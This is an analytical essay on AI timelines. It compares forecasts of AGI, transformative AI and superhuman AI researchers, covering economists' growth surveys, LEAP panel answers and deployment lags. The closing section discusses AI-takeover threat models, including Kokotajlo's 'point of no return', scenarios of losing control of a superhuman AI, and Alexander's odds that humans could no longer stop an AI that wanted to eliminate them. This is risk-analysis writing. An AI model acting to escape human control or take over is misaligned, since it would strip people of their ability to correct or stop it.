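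Under the bottleneck formula, an economy with a fixed mixture of tasks becomes 25 percent larger when a fifth of its work becomes free and nothing else changes. In the rapid scenario, AI can do most work. The economists' forecasts therefore imply that companies won't use it for much of that work, that it will save them little money, or that the remaining work will be hard to expand.

Small savings are more plausible under the scenario's wording, which requires AI to be only as cheap as people. A company gains little by replacing a worker with a machine that costs the same. AI could cost that much in 2030, but it would be surprising if it still did in 2050, given how fast compute has become cheaper and algorithms more efficient.

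Company reports so far fit the cautious view. Cunningham and colleagues cite a survey of more than 5,000 executives in which nine in ten had seen no effect of AI on their firm's productivity or employment over the past three years. On average, the executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4 percent over the next three. But their answers concern today's AI, as do most of the economists' own studies. Daron Acemoglu's estimate, among the lowest that Karger and colleagues review, is that AI adds about 0.07 percentage points a year to productivity growth. He assumes that companies will profitably automate only a small share of tasks in the near term. Someone could accept his reasoning and still expect explosive growth from AI that does nearly everything.

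Cunningham argued in 2025 that most disagreement about AI's economic effects came from different views of what AI would be able to do, not from different economics. Karger and colleagues found the opposite. Differences between the scenarios account for only 5.2 percent of the variation in forecasts, according to a summary quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Economists on AI and economic growth and employment* (2026). The rest comes from differing and uncertain views about what would happen within a given scenario.

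The exact percentage depends on the survey's design. A "rapid" scenario that also described how cheap and widespread AI had become would probably have separated the forecasts more. But the finding makes it hard to attribute low growth forecasts mainly to doubts about AI. If the economists learned that the rapid scenario was certain, their median forecast for the late 2040s would rise by about one percentage point.

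## How to compare a transformative AI forecast with an AGI forecast

In the economists' forecasts, AI can do most cognitive work but growth barely changes. Karnofsky's account of PASTA describes a world that AI transforms before anyone has built AGI. Whether someone should think transformative AI (TAI) is more or less likely than AGI by a given date depends on which of these outcomes they think is more probable.

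### The identity

By any date, there are four possibilities: AGI and a transformation have both happened, only AGI has, only a transformation has, or neither has. Each forecast covers two of them:

P(TAI) = P(both) + P(TAI without AGI)

P(AGI) = P(both) + P(AGI without TAI)

Subtracting the second line from the first leaves

P(TAI) − P(AGI) = P(TAI without AGI) − P(AGI without TAI)

"Without" means that the other event hasn't happened by that date, though it may happen later. The identity holds under any definitions, but all the probabilities must come from the same person.

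Suppose a forecaster gives AGI a 40 percent chance by 2040. They put the chance of a transformation by 2040 at 60 percent if AGI arrives by then and at 10 percent if it doesn't.

| | Transformation by 2040 | No transformation by 2040 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI by 2040 | 24% | 16% | 40% |
| No AGI by 2040 | 6% | 54% | 60% |
| Total | 30% | 70% | 100% |

This forecaster's probability for TAI comes to 30 percent, ten points below their probability for AGI, even though they think TAI could happen without AGI. That possibility adds six points, which is less than the 16 points lost to the chance that AGI arrives but hasn't transformed the world by 2040.

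If *a* is the chance of AGI, *p* the chance of a transformation given AGI and *q* the chance of one without it, TAI is more likely than AGI when

(1 − *a*) × *q* > *a* × (1 − *p*)

In the example, the order reverses if *p* rises above 85 percent, *q* rises above about 27 percent, or *a* falls below 20 percent.

| AGI by 2040 | Transformation if AGI arrives | Transformation if it doesn't | TAI by 2040 |
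|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 60% | 10% | 30% |
| 40% | 90% | 10% | 42% |
| 40% | 60% | 30% | 42% |
| 20% | 60% | 10% | 20% |
| 10% | 60% | 10% | 15% |

In the last row, AGI has become less likely, and TAI is now more likely than AGI. The probability of TAI also fell, but by a smaller amount, because part of it doesn't depend on AGI.

Whether AGI or TAI is more likely can also depend on the date. For 2060, the first forecaster might give AGI a 70 percent chance, and a transformation a 95 percent chance if AGI has arrived and a 40 percent chance if it hasn't. TAI by 2060 then has a 78.5 percent chance, which is higher than AGI's. So a person can consistently think AGI is more likely than TAI by 2040 but less likely by 2060, because AGI will have had more time to take effect by the later date.

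### When the definitions settle the order

Some definitions rule out one of the two outcomes, and one forecast then sets a limit on the other.

AGI implies TAI if every system that counts as AGI also counts as transformative. High-level machine intelligence (HLMI) implies TAI on Karnofsky's longer definition, because a machine that does every task more cheaply than people can also do the tasks of most jobs at roughly human cost. Anyone who gives HLMI a 40 percent probability must therefore give TAI at least 40 percent. A forecast for LEAP's version of AGI sets no such minimum for TAI. LEAP's definition excludes physical work and allows the system to cost up to five times as much as human labour, so such a system could exist without meeting Karnofsky's definition.

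TAI implies AGI if the definition of TAI requires general ability, as Agrawal, Brynjolfsson and Korinek's does, or if it requires that machines have taken over nearly all human work. Under either definition, if the chance of AGI is 40 percent, the chance of TAI is at most 40 percent.

Under most growth-based definitions of transformative AI, neither transformative AI nor AGI implies the other. Cotra's definition, as quoted in Kokotajlo's *Against GDP as a metric for AI timelines and takeoff speeds*, requires software that would accelerate growth tenfold if people used it everywhere it would be profitable. This is a test of capability, since software could pass it while sitting unused in a laboratory. A forecast based on it therefore leaves out the deployment lag that a forecast of measured growth includes.

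Even if neither TAI nor AGI implies the other, their two probabilities limit how likely TAI without AGI can be. If a person gives TAI a 35 percent chance by some date and AGI a 20 percent chance, they must give TAI without AGI at least 15 percent. That figure could be as high as 35 percent if they think AGI would have no transformative effect by then.

AGI is less likely to be transformative if it is defined loosely. In the Cybernews poll, 22.3 percent of respondents thought AGI already existed. Since no transformation has happened, AGI in their sense doesn't bring one quickly, so their AGI date is almost useless for forecasting TAI.

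### Two routes, each with a lag

The identity works for one date at a time. To see where the probabilities come from, it helps to model each route to TAI as an arrival date plus a deployment lag:

date of TAI = the earlier of (*A* + *L*) and (*S* + *M*)

*A* is the date of AGI, and *L* is the time AGI takes to transform the world. *S* is the date when narrower systems automate science, and *M* is the time their discoveries take to transform the world.

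Suppose AGI arrives in 2035 and needs 12 years, while automated science arrives in 2033 and needs eight. The first route gives 2047 and the second 2041, so TAI arrives in 2041. It comes by the route that doesn't need AGI, but still six years after AGI exists. TAI comes before AGI only if *S* + *M* is earlier than *A*, which means that automated science must have a head start longer than its own lag. (AGI might also help to deploy the discoveries, in which case the remaining years would go faster.)

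People who think automated AI research would produce AGI within a year or two therefore have little reason to expect TAI first. In his 2023 model of AI progress, which Open Philanthropy published, Davidson says the bigger dispute about how fast AI will take off is over a similar interval, the time from AI that has a huge impact but falls short of human level to AI that reaches human level.

Real forecasts need distributions for the dates and the lags. Scott Alexander's June 2026 Astral Codex Ten post, *My AI Opinions*, provides suitable inputs. He defines AGI as AI intelligent enough to do 90 percent of knowledge-work jobs, and separately forecasts how long after that AI will actually do half of them.

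| | 25% chance | 50% chance | 75% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI | by 2027 | by 2034 | by 2045 |
| Lag until AI does half of knowledge work | under 3 years | under 10 years | not given |

Alexander based the ten-year lag on personal computers, which he says took about 20 years to go from invaluable in most jobs to used in most jobs. AI has so far spread faster. He thinks it could shorten the lag further by doing the work of an IT department. He thinks regulation is the main reason the lag might exceed ten years. He left out the 75 percent figure because he expects other changes to make the idea of diffusion obsolete by then.

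The median date for AI doing half of knowledge work is probably later than 2044, the date you get by adding the median lag to the median AGI date. If the lag is unrelated to the date of AGI, and the probability is spread evenly between the dates Alexander names, the chance by the end of 2044 is about one in three. Adding the medians gives the right date only if early AGI always comes with a short lag and late AGI with a long one.

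The same calculation for the end of 2040 gives AGI a 64 percent chance. AI doing half of knowledge work has about a 28 percent chance if the lag is unrelated to when AGI arrives, and 43 percent if early AGI always brings a short lag. The right figure may be in between, because very fast AI progress would make both early AGI and quick adoption more likely. Alexander's most likely scenario has AGI in 2031 and more than half of jobs automated by the late 2030s, while both calculations put the chance of AI doing half of knowledge work by then below 50 percent.

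If we provisionally count AI doing half of knowledge work as a transformation, and give automated science a 10 percent chance of causing one by 2040, the total probability depends on how the two routes overlap. It rises from 28 to 35 percent if the routes are independent, and to 38 percent if they never both succeed. It stays at 28 percent if automated science succeeds only in worlds where AGI would have transformed things by 2040 anyway. In every case, TAI is far less likely than AGI by 2040, because the lag lowers TAI's probability more than automated science raises it.

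Assuming a single lag also simplifies too much. Alexander's median is four years from AGI to AI that is obviously smarter than the top human geniuses in 90 percent of fields, compared with his ten years for diffusion. He therefore expects superhuman AI to exist before human-level AI has finished spreading. If he is right, how long the first AGI takes to spread matters less, because a more powerful system would cause the transformation.

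### LEAP's two answers

The Forecasting Research Institute's LEAP panel has given answers that seem to make TAI more likely than AGI. In spring 2026 the panel forecast AI's impact by 2040 on the Technological Richter Scale, with which the election forecaster Nate Silver ranks technologies by their effect on society. The Forecasting Research Institute reports these average probabilities, from which the last row follows by subtraction:

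| Level of impact by 2040 | Example | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10, "technology of the epoch" | The rise of humans | 11% | 8.5% |
| 9, "technology of the millennium" | Agriculture | 24% | 23% |
| 8, "technology of the century" | Electricity | 35% | 34% |
| 7 or lower | Credit cards (level 7) | 30% | 34.5% |

Levels 9 and 10 are close to TAI in Karnofsky's sense, and the experts gave them a combined 35 percent, up from 32 percent in 2025. Level 9 may be slightly easier to reach than TAI, since Murphy and colleagues illustrate it with the printing press as well as the Industrial Revolution. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone's looser definition also counts electricity as transformative, which adds level 8 and doubles the total to 70 percent. The same answers therefore give either a 35 or a 70 percent chance of "transformative AI by 2040", depending on the definition.

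The experts' answers on AGI imply about a 20 percent chance by 2039 and, by linear interpolation, 22 percent by 2040. Someone who gave TAI a 35 percent chance by 2040 and AGI a 22 percent chance would have to give at least a 13 percent chance to a transformation without AGI. If AGI had not arrived by 2040, the chance that the world had been transformed anyway would therefore be at least one in six (13 out of 78). If that person also thought that AGI, should it arrive by 2040, had only a 60 percent chance of transforming the world by then, the chance of transformation without AGI would be 28 percent.

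But the 35 percent is an average across experts, whereas the AGI figures are medians. If five experts gave a transformation probabilities of 5, 10, 20, 50 and 90 percent, their median would be 20 percent and their average 35 percent, so the choice of statistic alone could create a gap of this size.

The institute has a good reason to use averages when panelists divide 100 percent among several categories. If one expert is certain of level 8, another of level 9 and a third of level 10, the median probability for every level is zero, whereas the averages still add up to 100. But averages give more influence to people with extreme views, and LEAP has many of them. When asked whether AI will solve or help to solve a Millennium Prize problem by 2040, a quarter of the experts gave a probability above 81 percent and another quarter gave one below 30 percent.

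There is also some evidence that high answers from a minority raised the Richter figure. Among experts who answered in both years, 53 percent now consider level 8 the most likely, so those who favour level 9 or 10 must be a minority. They probably account for a disproportionate share of the 35 percent.

The rule for settling the AGI question could explain a few more points of the gap. AGI counts only once most of the panel agrees that it exists, and checking *every* desk job could take a while. If the panel agrees three years after AGI arrives, AGI itself has about a 27 percent chance by 2040, which reduces the gap from 13 points to eight. A five-year delay would reduce it to four. However, panelists would probably agree faster in a world that AI had visibly transformed, and those are the cases that matter most here.

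Some experts may expect a transformation without AGI. LEAP's criterion for AGI requires so much breadth that AI could change science or warfare and still fail it by being poor at a few occupations. A technology can reach level 9 without being intelligent, as the printing press did. But a panelist who chooses level 9 needn't expect explosive growth. In Karger and colleagues' survey, the median AI expert forecast growth of only 3 percent for the late 2040s.

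The last possibility is that people's answers are inconsistent. The two totals can't prove this, because any pair of probabilities is consistent unless one event implies the other, but the answers could still be careless. The experts' average level rose by only 0.20 between the two surveys, but 26 percent of the participants who answered both times moved by more than a whole level. One level is the difference between credit cards and electricity. Large changes in both directions suggest that many people have only a rough idea of where AI belongs on the scale.

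The largest cause of the gap is probably that one question was summarized with an average and the other with a median, so it would be a mistake to cite these figures as evidence that experts expect TAI before AGI. The institute could check this by adding up each expert's probabilities for levels 9 and 10 and publishing the median of the totals.

It would be better still to ask directly for the chance that AI has reached level 9 by 2040 if AGI does not exist by then. The panel has answered conditional questions like this. For *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the Forecasting Research Institute asked about dangers under specific scenarios for AI progress, to estimate how much risk rapid progress would add. But the institute's older scenarios would not work as the "no AGI" condition if the forum post *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute’s “Longitudinal Expert AI Panel”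 survey* (2025) is right that even the slowest one describes AGI or something close to it.

### Superhuman AI researchers and top-expert AI

The forecasts from the AI Futures Project are easier to compare because the same people made them and one milestone nearly implies the other. AI that beats top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks (TED-AI) can also do AI research, so it should qualify as a Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR). This means SAR should be at least as likely as TED-AI by any date. If a forecaster gives SAR a 70 percent chance by the end of 2027 and TED-AI 50 percent, the 20-point difference is the chance that SAR has arrived by then but TED-AI has not.

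Zvi Mowshowitz puts the probability of SAR in 2027 somewhat below 50 percent. Given the implication, someone who agrees with him can't also accept the upper half of the AI Futures forecasters' 35 to 65 percent range for TED-AI before 2028.

Neither milestone is TAI in the sense of a transformation under way. SAR automates research on AI, not on medicine or energy, so it falls short of PASTA as well. If SAR arrives at the end of 2027, TED-AI follows a year later, and AI takes over half of knowledge work ten years after that, the last stage comes at the end of 2038, the year of Ord's median for TAI. Someone who forecasts 2027 and someone who forecasts 2038 may therefore agree about how AI will develop but be dating different stages of it.

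### A procedure for comparing two forecasts

Most misleading comparisons come from a mismatch that is easy to find once someone looks for it. These seven checks cover the usual ones:

1. *Event.* Write out both criteria in full and ask whether either implies the other. Even small differences in wording matter, as the gap between the AI Impacts dates for HLMI and full automation of labour shows.
2. *Stage.* Decide whether each forecast concerns a capability, its deployment or its effects, then add or remove a lag.
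3. *Resolution rule.* Find out who decides whether the event has happened, and read the original question, because a summary may describe it wrongly, as the first version of *Introducing LEAP* did.
4. *Conditions.* If a forecast assumes that the event happens eventually, multiply by the chance that it does. If it assumes that nobody slows AI down, allow for the chance that somebody will.
5. *Summary statistic.* Don't compare a mode with a median, or a median with an average. Where possible, compare probabilities for the same year instead of dates.
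6. *Date asked.* Check what the forecasters knew. Lifland's median for SAR moved from about 2030 to 2027 after METR's report on Anthropic, so a forecast of his from the summer of 2026 was out of date by the winter.
7. *Population.* Note who answered. In 2025, LEAP's experts gave AI a 32 percent chance of reaching at least level 9 by 2040, and the public gave it 22 percent.

Ord's headline median for TAI is 2038 and LEAP's for AGI is 2050, which seems to put TAI 12 years before AGI.

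| Check | Ord, 2038 | LEAP's experts, 2050 | Adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Event | AI that could take over if misaligned and is doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress | AI that outperforms strong professionals in all desk jobs | None possible, since neither implies the other |
| Stage | Capability and an effect on research | A product on sale | A capability date for Ord would be earlier |
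| Resolution rule | His own judgement | A majority of the panel | AGI itself perhaps three years earlier |
| Conditions | None | AGI before 2100 | 2050 becomes about 2057 |
| Statistic | One person's median | The median expert's median | None |
| Date asked | 2026 | April to May 2026 | None |
| Population | One person | A panel of experts | None possible |

After these adjustments the AGI date is about 2054, so the gap has grown from 12 years to 16. As the last row shows, the two dates come from different people, and the identity holds only within one set of beliefs, so neither gap is evidence that TAI comes first.

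Ord's own views suggest the opposite order, with AGI before TAI. In *Broad Timelines* he says it is already debatable whether AI has reached AGI, so he would presumably date it well before 2038. His TAI target is also demanding. He gives three examples of a large enough change, any one of which would be sufficient: AI that could take over from humanity, AI that has made half of all people permanently unemployable, and AI that has doubled the rate of technological progress. But his 2038 date is for AI that meets the first condition and is also doubling the rate of progress, which can't happen earlier than meeting just one of those two conditions.

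A fairer comparison uses the closest question that LEAP's panel answered. Ord gives TAI a 50 percent chance by 2038, while the experts gave levels 9 and 10 an average of 35 percent by 2040. The events still differ somewhat, but Ord probably expects a transformation sooner than the panel does. This disagreement is about the speed of AI and doesn't show whether TAI or AGI will come first.

Other AGI medians give a different impression. Kokotajlo's median for TED-AI is 2030, Metaculus's for its first general AI system is November 2030, and Alexander's is 2034. Compared with these, Ord's median of 2038 makes TAI look like a consequence of AGI that arrives four to eight years later. That may be true, but these comparisons are no better evidence for it than the comparison with LEAP was for the reverse.

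### Which date matters for which decision

Sarma and colleagues recommend that decision-makers time each policy according to the kind of evidence relevant to it. Safety and security measures should follow what AI can do, because a dangerous ability matters as soon as it exists. Policies for workers can respond to changes in the labour market. Someone planning security at an AI company therefore needs forecasts of SAR or AGI, while a ministry planning unemployment insurance needs forecasts of deployment. A pension fund cares mostly about growth and interest rates, so an AGI date is of little use to it without an estimate of the lag before AGI affects them.

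Sarma and colleagues also want governments to agree in advance on signs that would make them reconsider. Their examples are AI that can complete several-week software projects by itself and AI that substantially automates more than half of AI research. Both are capability milestones, and if either happened soon, plans that assume long timelines would need revising even if economic statistics looked normal.

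For people choosing a career or a long project, Ord prefers TAI forecasts to AGI forecasts. He estimates that a book needs about five years to have a real impact, and he gives TAI about a one in five chance of arriving within that time. That leaves the book about an 80 percent chance of mattering before TAI comes, so the forecast gives little reason to give up on it. An AGI date might have discouraged him unnecessarily. He nearly didn't write an earlier book, *The Precipice*, because he worried that AGI might be too close.

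People who want to reduce the risks from AI may need a different date altogether. Kokotajlo, in *The date of AI Takeover is not the day the AI takes over*, argues that they should care about the *point of no return*, when they lose most of their ability to change the outcome. He credits Ord with the underlying idea, which is to concentrate on the time when people can still act instead of on the time when the disaster happens. Kokotajlo gives three examples:

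- A company has a superhuman AI under control but doesn't know how to make it safe, and competitors are about to release their own.
- Narrow AI systems earn so much money that political opposition makes it impossible to slow their development.
- AI tools for persuasion damage public debate so badly that governments and AI projects can't be brought to take the risk seriously.

The second and third require neither AGI nor a transformation in Karnofsky's sense.

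In his essay on GDP, Kokotajlo explains why the point of no return could also come before growth accelerates. Faster growth requires certain AI abilities, followed by a lag while companies build factories and products. A point of no return requires different abilities and involves a different lag, so there is no reason for the two dates to coincide. For example, an AI that costs $1 million a day to run is too expensive to replace ordinary workers, but a political faction that wants a brilliant strategist might pay for it.

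Kokotajlo also cites European colonialism. By 1700 European powers ruled most of the Americas and dominated the oceans, and other societies could do little to reverse this. Yet growth in world output didn't really pick up until around 1850. Kokotajlo warns against relying heavily on the analogy and accepts that the point of no return could also come at the same time as faster growth or years later. His argument therefore supports the modest claim that growth is an unreliable signal of how much time is left to act.

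Alexander gives a 25 percent chance that the point of no return comes within three years of AGI, 50 percent within ten and 75 percent within 50. He defines it as the time after which people would have no plausible chance of stopping an AI that wanted to eliminate them, which is narrower than Kokotajlo's definition. He also counts from AGI, but two of Kokotajlo's examples could happen before AGI exists.

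Nobody can reliably observe the point of no return, even afterwards, which is its main drawback. When Lifland wrote in November 2026 that humanity might lose control of its future within three to 12 months, people immediately asked what he meant. Mowshowitz quotes a reply from an OpenAI employee who complained that some people use such phrases for human extinction and others for a gradual loss of influence. Kokotajlo himself expects influence to fade over a long period and allows that this may have begun years ago. Predictions of such a date could never be scored, so it can't replace measurable targets like SAR. It is useful for planning, where a vague estimate of the date that matters can be worth more than a precise estimate of some other date.

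The point of no return also depends on what people do in the meantime. Sarma and colleagues note that a decision-maker can learn little from a 20 percent forecast about whether a particular action would change that probability, and they recommend separate forecasts for different policies. A government considering a pause in AI development, for example, would need two estimates of the point of no return, one with the pause and one without.
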